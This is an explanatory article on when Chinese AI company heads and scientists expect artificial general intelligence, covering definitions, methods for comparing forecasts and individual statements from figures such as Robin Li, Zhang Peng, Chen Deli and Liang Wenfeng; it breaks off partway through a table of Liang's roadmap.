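# When Chinese AI leaders and scientists expect artificial general intelligence

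## What is an AGI forecast, and how can two of them be compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Company founders, senior scientists and heads of research institutes in China have said publicly when they expect it, and their answers range from a few years to several decades. They disagree partly about the technology itself, but some of the spread arises only because they mean different things by AGI, or because someone has turned a vague remark into a specific year.

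### AGI and the terms around it

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

AGI still has no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires it to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten cognitive abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Others think AI may already qualify as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, who has speculated that some commercial models are a kind of AGI. She notes that Anthropic's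 model Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that clearly surpasses people across nearly all tasks. Yang Yanqing and An Xu set a higher bar in Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), reserving the term for a system that outperforms whole organisations of tens of thousands of top experts. A summary that confuses ASI with AGI can therefore misstate a forecast by years.

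Speakers tend to justify their dates with one of a few ideas. One is the scaling route, the view that scaling large language models (the technology behind chatbots), with improvements along the way, leads to AGI. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The term has recently broadened because many developers now also use extra computing power while a model is answering, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues record in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

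Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning from experience after its training has ended. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces the next, better AI. Models already help with that research, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this limited help from the automation of all or nearly all of the work. A speaker who gives a year for "self-improvement" could mean either. Embodied intelligence is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, usually through a robot.

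### The Chinese term

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng), literally "general artificial intelligence". Because "general" comes before "artificial intelligence", the term can also mean AI with general uses, and specialists differ on how much this matters. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that writers use the term for broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above human level. The translation of Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an article about a leading Chinese AI scientist, uses "general purpose AI" for much the same reason.

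Hannas and Chang sounded less worried when Kuo interviewed them for *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*. They said their team had studied thousands of documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 has more than one English translation. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 commits to exploring development paths for it. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates the term as "artificial general intelligence", while the translation of the plan on the website of WKO, the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber, uses "general AI". The state-run *Economic Daily*, which Heide quotes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, has explained the term as a system with "universality,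 autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", a definition that doesn't compare the system with people.

A forecaster who uses the newspaper's meaning could give an earlier year than one who means human-level AI. It is unclear which meaning a forecast uses unless the speaker adds "AGI" in Latin letters or talks about human ability, which removes most of the doubt.

### Who is speaking

A founder runs a company that has to raise money and recruit staff. An academician is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which is the country's highest scientific rank. Membership is an honour rather than a job, so academicians also work in industry and head institutes. An institute head runs a research body, usually with state backing, and often has their own research programme to defend.

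Founders' statements are harder to compare because people at the same company often don't share a definition of AGI. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* points out that a public remark therefore frequently reflects one person's view. In the same piece, Song-Chun Zhu, who runs an institute with AGI in its name, says that most company people who talk about AGI use it as a fundraising term.

These bodies come up most often:

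- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is the AI company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with backing from his hedge fund.
- Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up from 2023, makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba's Qwen team builds the e-commerce group's language models. Another Alibaba laboratory, the DAMO Academy, had announced the goal of a world-leading AGI model by June 2021, according to Hannas and colleagues.
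- Baidu, the search company, develops the ERNIE models.
- The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the institute that Zhu returned from the United States to found in September 2020. It shares a state key laboratory with Peking University, according to the profile in World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026).
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a separate non-profit institute, which Heide names among the city's most advanced.

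### The forms a forecast takes

People rarely answer the question "when?" with a plain year. The examples in this table are invented, and each speaker is talking in 2026.

| Form | Example | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | "Around 2032" | 2032 |
| Range | "In five to ten years" | 2031 to 2036 |
| Lower bound | "More than ten years away" | Not before 2036, and no arrival year |
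| Probability | "A 50 percent chance by 2035" | Even odds at 2035 |
| Staged roadmap | "Reliable agents by 2028, AI researchers by 2031, then AGI" | Years for two stages, and only "after 2031" for AGI |
| Refusal to date | "Nobody can know" | No year |

Forecasts given as probabilities hold the most information and lose the most when a headline reduces them to one date. Legg used to publish a forecast at the end of each year, and *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) reproduces one, a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail towards late dates) that peaks at 2025 and has a mean of 2028. The year by which AGI has even odds of arriving lies between those two. A reporter could have printed any of the three as Legg's date. Someone who gives "a 10 percent chance by 2030" does not expect AGI by then, and may hold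 the same view as a colleague who says "2040".

People who decline to give a date should not be charted as if they had predicted a late one. In the same 2016 review, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton declines to predict more than five years ahead because, he says, nobody can see much further. Yang and An report that researchers see little scientific value in predicting the precise timing of a technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human control or understanding.

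### From words to a year

The implied year of a forecast is the year it was made plus the number of years stated. If one scientist said "within ten years" in 2019 and another said the same in 2026, the implied years are 2029 and 2036. The same calculation can be used to compare one person's forecasts over time. A founder who said "ten years" in 2023 and "seven years" in 2026 has not become more optimistic, since both forecasts imply 2033. If the founder had said "ten years" both times, the implied year would have moved from 2033 to 2036.

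"Within" sets a deadline, so the scientist who said "within ten years" in 2026 would be right if AGI arrived in 2028. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong turned old predictions into single years by taking the midpoint of any range, and had to judge case by case whether a phrase like "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts' reworked version of the collection Armstrong used, objects that a midpoint rule can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the two speakers probably mean much the same thing.

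AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, described forecasts with two years instead of one. The first is the earliest year from which the speaker implies that human-level AI is more likely than not, and the second is the latest year at which the speaker implies that it is still unlikely. A forecast of "about 2045" gives both years, but "not by 2050" gives only the second, because someone who says it may think human-level AI is just as unlikely in 2065.

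A lower bound cannot be meaningfully averaged with a date. If one hypothetical forecaster says "2030" and another says, in 2026, "more than ten years away", averaging 2030 and 2036 gives 2033, a year the second forecaster has ruled out. 2036 is only a lower bound, not that person's estimate. If their private guess is 2090, the average is 2060, and if it is "never", there is no average.

The median, the middle value when the answers are put in order, can sometimes still be found when a forecaster gives only an earliest year. If a third forecaster says "2034", the median of the three is 2034, because every year allowed by "not before 2036" is later. If the bound were "not before 2032", the median could be anywhere from 2032 to 2034. Counting how many of the three expect AGI by 2035 is safer still.

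A few extreme answers can greatly shift an average arrival date, even when everyone names a year. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports an expert survey from 2012 and 2013 in which participants from one conference gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of human-level machines. Their median answer was 2048 and their mean was 2092. Nobody can forecast a date much before the present, but respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean.

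### How the definition moves the date

A forecaster can truthfully give several dates for AGI without changing their view of the future, because the date depends on what counts as AGI. For example, someone might think that AI reached human level in some tasks by 2024, will reach it in all intellectual tasks by 2032, and will do physical work as well as people by 2045. That person could accurately say "AGI is here", "AGI in 2032" or "AGI in 2045".

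Matching humans on some tasks is the lowest standard, and Amodei's remark about coding is close to it. For intellectual tasks as a whole, Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties, including learning, memory and social cognition. Beating the sample's median on all ten is a much lower standard than reaching the 99th percentile on all ten, yet people could reasonably call either one human level.

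Definitions of AGI differ most sharply on whether it must include physical skills. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) leaves bodily and sensorimotor skills out of its test of general intelligence, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats them as adding to generality but not required for it. By contrast, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus under which a single system must pass three of five tests, one of which is making a cup of coffee. The question is relevant in China because Zhu's definition concerns an agent that finds tasks for itself in its surroundings.

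This can shift dates by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median year for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes to deploy a capability across the economy. But deployment can hardly explain the whole gap, because the researchers were estimating when every occupation would become automatable, and a machine that outperforms people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Much of the gap seems to come from how the questions were worded.

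Other forecasts differ because some predict when AGI will be developed and others predict when its deployment will have large effects. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### What to record

To compare two statements, you need to know when each was made, its exact words, the definition of AGI behind it and the kind of source it comes from.

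A forecast such as "within ten years" has to be counted from the date of the remark. Zhu spoke at a Peking University forum on 11 January 2025, Yuan's article appeared the next day, and the English translation is dated 29 January. A delay of less than three weeks doesn't matter, but if a translation appeared a year after the remark, counting from the translation's date would make the forecast a year too late.

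The exact words matter because small differences in wording change the kind of forecast. In Chinese, 十年内 means "within ten years" (a deadline), 十年左右 means "about ten years" (an approximate date) and 十年以上 means "more than ten years" (a lower bound). A hurried summary can reduce all three to "ten years". Many speakers don't define AGI, and in those cases the entry for the definition should be blank.

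Speakers usually choose what to say in a speech, but an interviewee's answer depends partly on the question. Someone who privately expects AGI by 2030 can be asked whether it will exist by 2060, answer yes, and be recorded as forecasting 2060. AI Impacts describes this distortion in its own data. A leak may preserve only a listener's notes, so it is weak evidence for details such as whether the speaker said "within" or "about". It is worth keeping the Chinese original alongside a translation, because the translator may have chosen the English letters "AGI".

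## When do the heads of Chinese AI companies expect AGI?

Neither Robin Li of Baidu nor Zhang Peng of Zhipu has named a year in which he expects AGI, but Li said in 2024 that it was more than ten years away, and Zhang doubts that AI will match people across the board by 2030. Two company researchers have been more specific. Luo Fuli, who leads the model team at the phone and car maker Xiaomi, speaks of two years, and Chen Deli of DeepSeek speaks of ten to twenty. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the cybersecurity company 360, gave the shortest estimate, and its deadline has already passed.

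| Speaker | Date of statement | Forecast | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Early 2024 | The wait shrinks from ten years to one | 2025 |
| Luo Fuli, Xiaomi | About April 2026 | Possible within two years | By 2028 |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | 30 September 2025 | By 2030, ahead of people in some respects and far behind in many | Probably not by 2030 |
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek | November 2025 | A horizon of 10 to 20 years | 2035 to 2045 |
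| Robin Li, Baidu | 22 May 2024 | More than ten years away | Not before 2034 |

Li comes last because his estimate has no upper end.

### Zhou Hongyi: one year

In February 2024 OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that turns a written description into video. According to Coinlive, Zhou responded that Sora would shorten the wait for AGI "from 10 years to 1 year", which moved his implied date from 2034 to 2025.

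In Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US*, Zhou explained why Sora impressed him. He said drawing software can produce a picture of a dog in the snow without understanding either, but a video of the dog playing as snow falls requires common sense about the real world. However, a model could learn what falling snow usually looks like without being able to reason about snow. If a model did learn common sense from video, that would remove one of the oldest obstacles to AGI, but the model would still lack other human abilities, such as continuing to learn on the job.

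Zhou was also much more cautious when he spoke to Global Times. He told the paper that Sora brings AGI "a step closer", which does not imply a date, and that AI may not disrupt every industry quickly. The second claim would be surprising if he expected human-level AI in a year. Because Coinlive's report is second-hand, the one-year forecast deserves less weight than the others here.

Zhou's prediction also turned out to be wrong by most standards. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months after his deadline, scored only 57 percent on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. His prediction would be correct only under a much looser definition of AGI.

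### Luo Fuli: within two years

Luo's team builds Xiaomi's MiMo language models. She said on a business podcast that AGI could arrive within two years and that progress stood at about 20 percent, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. Xiaomi released MiMo V2.5 Pro on 22 April 2026, according to Doubleword's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, so the interview probably took place around then, and her two-year period would end in spring 2028.

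It is unclear what Luo's 20 percent measures. Covering the other 80 percent in two years would take 40 percentage points a year. The figure is also strangely low compared with the 57 percent that GPT-5 had scored on the Hendrycks test the year before. Luo is either using a harder standard or measuring something else, such as the share of the necessary research that is finished.

The speed-up she reports in her team's work makes her forecast easier to understand. She asked each of about 100 staff to hold at least 100 rounds of dialogue a day with OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). She said the team now produces in three or four weeks what used to take about 40 weeks, which is ten to thirteen times as fast. If that pace held, the team would do at least twenty years of research at the old pace in the next two years.

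However, twenty years' worth of code could easily yield far less than twenty years' worth of improvement in models. Agents can write code and analyse results much faster than people, but a large training run still takes weeks and a laboratory has a limited number of chips. Luo also said that AGI *could* arrive within two years, which someone might say while thinking it less likely than not.

### Zhang Peng: superhuman in places by 2030

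Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, said on 30 September 2025 that superintelligence may be available by 2030 but would surpass people only in some respects, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025). Zhipu released its GLM-4.6 model the same day. About a week earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

Zhang's actual remarks were closer to a denial. He called the concept too vague to tie to a timeline. He said that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 "might mean surpassing humans in one or several aspects", with AI still far behind in many others. Such a system would be neither AGI nor superintelligent in the usual sense.

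The optimistic half of Zhang's sentence also predicts very little, because AI has surpassed people in some respects since at least 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Only the half about AI falling short could turn out wrong. It means that Zhang thinks AGI is unlikely by 2030, but it doesn't rule out any later year.

Zhang sounded more hopeful in a conversation with Fang Sanwen, who founded the investor platform Xueqiu. In Geopolitechs' translation, *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he says that AGI can in all likelihood be achieved if people define it sensibly, and that the real question is how long it will take, but he doesn't answer it. They discuss DeepSeek's R1 model, so they spoke after its release in January 2025. It is unclear whether this was before or after the September remark, and therefore whether Zhang has changed his mind.

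Zhang favours a definition of AGI based on behaviour, like the one Alan Turing used for intelligence in 1950. In one common version he describes, AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. This lets a company list the abilities, see where its models fall short and work backwards to a research plan. Zhang adds that Zhipu has its own definition and has aimed at AGI since its first day.

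A system that is far behind people in many areas does not qualify as AGI even if the standard is the average person, although that standard should lead to an early forecast. Zhang's two statements are consistent if he thinks that AGI is achievable and will probably come after 2030.

Zhang's history of the field may explain why he goes no further. Researchers first thought that better algorithms would lead straight to AGI, he says. Then they worried about running out of data, and after that about computing power. Now some of them blame the algorithms again, because models learn inefficiently and tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Zhang calls this an upward spiral. Anyone who predicts when AGI will arrive from the current bottleneck has to assume that no other will follow.

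Zhang also recalls that AI researchers were already promising general AI within 20 years before 1973. The Lighthill Report, a review of the field published that year, described how far it had fallen short, and investment dropped.

### Chen Deli: ten to twenty years

Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, spoke for the company at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, on a panel with the heads of five other Hangzhou companies. Geopolitechs' English *Full Transcript* names him as Victor Chen. His estimate is separate from anything DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said about when to expect AGI.

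Chen said that the problems of today's models can be solved over "a 10 to 20 year horizon for AGI". This most naturally means that he expects AGI between 2035 and 2045. He may have meant only that twenty years is long enough, in which case he expects AGI by 2045 and it could come well before 2035. He had just described the same problems as "near term issues", which gives the second reading some support.

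Chen's standard for AGI is stable general intelligence across domains, like people's. He argued that current models lack it because they can excel in very complex fields yet do strangely badly at things people find simple. He attributed this unevenness to how developers build models. A model's parameters no longer change once training ends, so it can't learn from what happens to it afterwards. People are born with a few instincts and the ability to learn, and they pick up nearly everything else over a lifetime.

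Chen therefore wants continual learning in realistic surroundings, using more than text and with some connection to the physical world. Nobody has fully worked out how to do that, which is a fair reason for a long estimate. But he also gave a reason for a shorter one. ChatGPT often got primary-school arithmetic wrong when it appeared three years earlier, and by 2025 AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. He expects progress to jump when AI crosses certain thresholds. If continual learning is one of them, his range could be much too late.

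At the same event Chen set out what he expects AI to do to work, and the periods line up with his forecast for AGI:

- For the next three to five years, until about 2028 to 2030, people and AI are in a "honeymoon phase", because AI can't yet do many jobs alone but makes the people who use it more productive.
- Five to ten years out, from about 2030 to 2035, AI starts to replace some jobs, and he thinks technology companies should warn the public which ones will go first.
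- Ten to twenty years out, from about 2035 to 2045, AI may replace most jobs and severely shake the social order.

The last period matches Chen's timeline for AGI. He seems to mean a system that can take over most human work, which is a higher bar than passing a set of cognitive tests. Someone who expected AI to pass those tests in 2030 could still agree with his whole timetable for jobs. Chen called himself an optimist about technology and a pessimist about society, and he didn't think anyone could stop the development, because companies profit from replacing labour.

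### Robin Li: more than ten years, then no date

Li, who founded Baidu and still runs it, said at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, on 22 May 2024 that other people expected AGI in two or five years, but "I think [it] is more than 10 years away", NBC Bay Area reported. He defined AGI as a computer or AI that is as smart as a human, or sometimes smarter. He said the most powerful models were far from that and nobody knew how to get there.

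Li's estimate of "more than ten years" is a lower bound, which falls in May 2034. His reason, that nobody knows the method for reaching AGI, supports a bound better than it supports a date. But not knowing the method is as consistent with finding it in 2027 as in 2060, so to conclude "more than ten years", Li also needed to believe that progress was slow.

In 2024, Li wanted AGI but thought that other people's dates for it were too early. He said everyone else was shocked by how fast AI had improved, while to him it was too slow. Yicai, which reported the same talk, adds that he looked forward to the economic effects of human-level AI. Li reasoned that a country's output is its population multiplied by what each person produces, so with AGI a country like France could have the productivity of eight billion people.

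Eighteen months later, Li had largely lost interest in AGI. "I'm not even convinced that there is so-called AGI", he told TIME at Baidu's annual conference in November 2025 (Campbell 2026, *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, published 25 January 2026). By AGI he meant a single model that fits every purpose and is better than anyone in every respect. Asked whether he was putting AGI to one side, he replied that he didn't think about it a lot.

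Li's answer changed from "more than ten years" to "never", but he also changed his definition of AGI, so he hasn't necessarily pushed back his forecast for the same thing. In 2024 he meant AI as smart as a person. In the interview he meant one model that beats everybody at everything, which is closer to superintelligence. Li could doubt that such a model will ever exist and still expect human-level AI by 2036. He withdrew his old estimate in the interview without giving a new one.

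Li's argument against the all-purpose model draws on how Baidu works. The company trains its ERNIE models to be good at what particular products need, such as search and the "digital humans" that sell goods in live video streams. Li thinks no developer, including OpenAI and Google, can be best at everything. He adds that even someone as clever as Einstein can't solve a problem without knowing it exists, and that Chinese companies know about problems in factories that Americans have never heard of.

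This is a reasonable argument about business, but it has little bearing on whether AGI is possible. A system that doesn't know about a problem lacks information, which a capable enough system could get by asking, as a consultant does in a new factory. AGI also doesn't require one model to be the best at everything.

Li's sense of the pace of AI had also changed. In Paris he had ruled out AGI within the coming decade. When Campbell asked him in late 2025 how AI might transform society in ten years, he said it was very hard to imagine, because a year earlier he could not have imagined how powerful AI had since become.

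He has since turned to "self-evolution", the focus of his keynote at Baidu's developer conference on 13 May 2026, where he called it a defining theme of the AI era (TechNode, 2026). He also said that competition was moving from models to agents, but neither idea indicates when he expects AGI.

### Founders who aim for AGI without dating it

Some of the founders who talk most about AGI have given dates for many other things, but not for AGI itself, and people can easily mistake those dates for AGI forecasts.

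Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and a professor at Tsinghua University, sent his staff a letter titled "The Giant Wave Has Come" on 11 July 2026. He announced a two-year plan called "Touch High", under which Zhipu would put research ahead of short-term income and head straight for what he called the next high ground of AGI. National Business Daily lists the plan's four parts: long tasks, teams of agents that run themselves, models that train themselves, and safety. In the letter, which 36Kr published, Tang describes AGI as the end point and short-term profit as scenery along the way.

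Tang doesn't promise AGI within two years of July 2026, since the next high ground is only a stage on the route to it. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, comes fairly close to suggesting that Tang expects AGI by 2028, because it describes three of the four parts as mountains with AGI on the far side.

The plan's length may reflect Zhipu's funding more than any view of the technology. On 9 July, two days before the letter, Zhipu placed new shares worth about HK$31.4 billion, and it told investors it would spend the proceeds by the end of 2027. The commentary treats the letter as an account of how Zhipu will spend that money.

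In May 2026, Tang wrote on X that the ability to do long tasks was the most likely breakthrough of the year, which is the closest he has come to a dated forecast. He meant tasks that a model works on for hours or weeks after a person sets the goal, such as looking for a flaw in software by reading the code, building a test environment and trying one attack after another. In November he called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, as Levi Li reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026).

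Yan Junjie, founder of the model developer MiniMax, announced in a letter of 10 July 2026 that he would take no pay until AGI arrives. He also promised to give long-serving staff some of his own shares, equal to 4 percent of the company, over four years, and to put another 1 percent into supporting open-source work. The four-year period applies only to the shares. The pledge about pay has no end date, so it doesn't indicate when Yan expects AGI.

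The pledge is also weak evidence of what he believes. At MiniMax's market value that weekend, about HK$84 billion, the shares he is giving away were worth more than HK$4 billion. A founder with holdings on that scale gives up little by forgoing a salary, no matter when he expects AGI. National Business Daily notes that he wrote in response to swings in the share price, as restrictions on early investors' sales began to expire.

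Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, has given dates for two developments that might lead towards AGI. At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 25 March 2026, he said that AI research would change greatly from that year on, with the training of large models entering a third stage, led by AI. 新浪网's report of the speech, *月之暗面创始人杨植麟：AI研究进入AI主导阶段* (2026), is dated July. At an industry conference on 16 June, he repeated that AI would lead research in 2026 and 2027, and added that AI's coding ability would see a fundamental breakthrough in the next two or three years (2028 or 2029).

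AI that leads research in 2027 can hardly be doing all of it if the breakthrough in coding may not come until 2029, because so much AI research consists of writing code. Yang probably means that AI will do most of the work while people still choose the direction. That is well short of full recursive self-improvement, and it would be a mistake to treat 2027 as his date for AGI.

The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 also narrowed Yang's dates in the headings of its report on the June speech. In the text, Yang expects the coding breakthrough in two or three years, but the subheading above it says "within two years". The headline reduces 2026 and 2027 to 2027 alone.

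### Robots and the "ChatGPT moment"

Heads of Chinese robotics companies make many more dated forecasts than the founders of model companies do. Most of these forecasts are for a "ChatGPT moment" for robots, which is a different event from AGI. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, ordinary people found a language model useful, even though it was not AGI and still made plenty of elementary mistakes. Robots could reach the same point while remaining far below people in most respects. AGI could also arrive without a ChatGPT moment for robots, if AGI covers only intellectual tasks.

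Wang Xingxing, founder of the humanoid robot maker Unitree, has given the most exact definition. He would say the moment has arrived when robots can complete about 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar settings, following spoken or written instructions. A robot that met this standard but failed every task in the remaining settings would complete 64 percent of tasks overall (0.8 × 0.8, if every setting has the same number of tasks).

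Wang shortened his forecast for humanoid AI's "ChatGPT moment" in 2026. On 20 August, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, he said it could come in two to three years at the fastest, or five to ten at the slowest. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reports that he was saying one or two years by the industry fair that opened in Shanghai on 12 October.

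His reason was the arrival of GPT-6, OpenAI's latest generation of models, which Unitree has been testing on its robots with what he called very good results. He thought its successor, due in 2027, might completely remove the remaining bottlenecks. He said his biggest mistake of the past decade was not believing in AI enough. But he admitted that Unitree had not deployed its robots on a large scale, because they are not yet efficient or versatile enough. He made his August forecast the day after Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai and closed up 460 percent.

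Some coverage of Wang's August forecast also left out his slower scenario. The summary of The Jerusalem Post's *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots* says the breakthrough could come "within two to three years", which makes his best case sound something like a deadline.

Others in the industry disagree about the timing, and partly about what they are timing:

- Yao Maoqing, co-founder of the robotics firm AgiBot, told a forum in Macau on 8 September 2026 that AI for robots would reach the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in three to five years. That implies 2029 to 2031, as Ang reported in *Humanoids will have their ‘GPT-3.5’ moment within 5 years* (2026).
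- The head of a company that develops "robot brains" expected humanoids to carry out most general tasks from spoken instructions as soon as 2027, but to take much longer to become useful at home, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026).
- Zhu Qiuguo, who builds robot dogs and humanoids in Hangzhou, said at Wuzhen in November 2025 that robots might enter factories and homes at scale in five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. He wasn't sure that current models could solve the problem of handling objects.

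Zhu's later dates are for widespread use, which comes after a breakthrough, so his forecast may be closer to Wang's than it appears.

On the same panel in Wuzhen, Wang said that a general model for robots might itself be AGI, and was perhaps the most likely way to reach it. If he still thinks so, a forecast for such a model would be a forecast for AGI. But his 80 percent test sets a much lower bar, and he has not said when a robot model would match people's general abilities, so his estimate of one or two years should not be counted as an AGI forecast.

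### How far apart are the company forecasts?

The implied years run from 2025 to 2045, though what Li said in Paris sets no upper limit. Without Zhou's expired forecast, the earliest is Luo's 2028. Two of the five statements give only a time when AGI will not come, so no average can be calculated. Zhou's and Luo's years fall before 2030, while Zhang's, Chen's and Li's fall after it, so the median could be anywhere between 2030 and 2045.

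Only three of the five run a company, and none of those three has a current forecast of when AGI will arrive. The year Zhou forecast has passed, Zhang gives only a year by which he thinks AGI is unlikely, and Li no longer stands by an estimate. The two forecasts that are still open come from Luo and Chen, who do research. The industry also includes Alibaba, Huawei and many start-ups, so it would be unwise to treat these five people's views as those of Chinese AI companies in general.

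The spread probably exaggerates how much these people disagree today. Four of the five statements date from 2024 or 2025. Luo's, the only one from 2026, is the shortest forecast still open, and she made it after watching agents speed up her own team's work. Chen spoke five months before her and Li almost two years before, and Li has since said the pace of change surprised him. Wang's revision was about robots, but it shows how much a new generation of models can change a founder's estimate in under two months. If Chen and Zhang answered again now, they might well give earlier years than they did in 2025.

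## What has DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said about the date?

Liang Wenfeng said in July 2024 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away. In May 2026 he told investors which steps he expects on the way to AGI, but he gave no year for any of the remaining steps. The only record of the May 2026 remarks is a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed.

### The 2024 interview

Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, named DeepSeek in May 2023 and said it would work on real human-level AI, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), published by the Chinese outlet Waves. A year later, Waves asked Liang how long AGI would take. "It could be two, five, or ten years", he replied, adding that it would happen in our lifetimes. The quote is from *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's English translation of the interview.

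The implied years, counting from July 2024, are 2026, 2029 and 2034. The first has passed, and by May 2026 Liang evidently didn't expect AGI to arrive in time. He told investors that month that Chinese models might match foreign ones in 2026, but that this would still not be AGI.

That doesn't make his forecast wrong, because he only said that AGI *could* take two years. The only firm claim in his answer is that AGI will come in our lifetimes. Liang was born in the 1980s, so that deadline could fall in the 2060s or later. The fairest summary of his answer is a loose range of 2026 to 2034, with a much later outer limit.

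Liang also said even his own company had no agreed roadmap to AGI. DeepSeek was betting on mathematics and code, on multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), and on language itself. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go, because in all three a program can check its own answers and so teach itself. He thought AGI might also require contact with the real world.

### How reliable is the leaked transcript?

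Liang met investors online in May 2026, around the time DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round. A PDF of what he supposedly told them began to circulate on 22 July. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), published in National Business Daily, reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed both the meeting and the content. It says the meeting lasted 3 hours 44 minutes, and that Liang spoke for about two and a half hours, then took questions for about an hour.

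Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post a few days after the leak that DeepSeek had not confirmed the document. It was still officially unconfirmed in late October, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

Some other evidence suggests that the meeting took place. On 18 June, a month before the leak, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly stressed the goal of AGI to investors in May. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which would be odd if the leak were forged.

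The exact wording is much less certain than the fact that the meeting took place. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) published the full text and explained that speech-recognition software had produced it and an AI had then tidied it up. Huxiu had not heard the recording and warned that names, numbers and phrasing could be wrong. The file dates the meeting to 20 May.

Some of the errors are easy to find. An investor asks about a coding agent reaching the level of "Office" and "MIS", which are probably Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models. Momentum Works (2026), which translated the questions and answers into English, instead says "MIS" is the name of DeepSeek's own training software.

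In another passage, Liang calls "not open-sourcing" a concession to others, although he defends open source throughout the meeting. In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, Wu (2026) suspects a transcription mistake, and other versions of the text omit the "not".

The transcript is therefore good evidence for the ideas Liang explained at length and returned to when questioned, including everything important in his roadmap. It is weaker evidence for individual figures and for arguments that depend on a single word.

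### The steps to AGI

Liang compared the development of AI to climbing a ladder, in which each step uses the ones below it.

| Step | What it adds | Year Liang gave |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model works through a problem in stages before it answers | 2025 ("last year") |
| Agents | The model uses tools and carries out tasks | 2026 ("this year") |
| Continual learning | The model goes on learning after its training | None |
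| Self-iteration | The model develops its own successor | None |
| Embodied intelligence | AI does housework and looks after old people | None |

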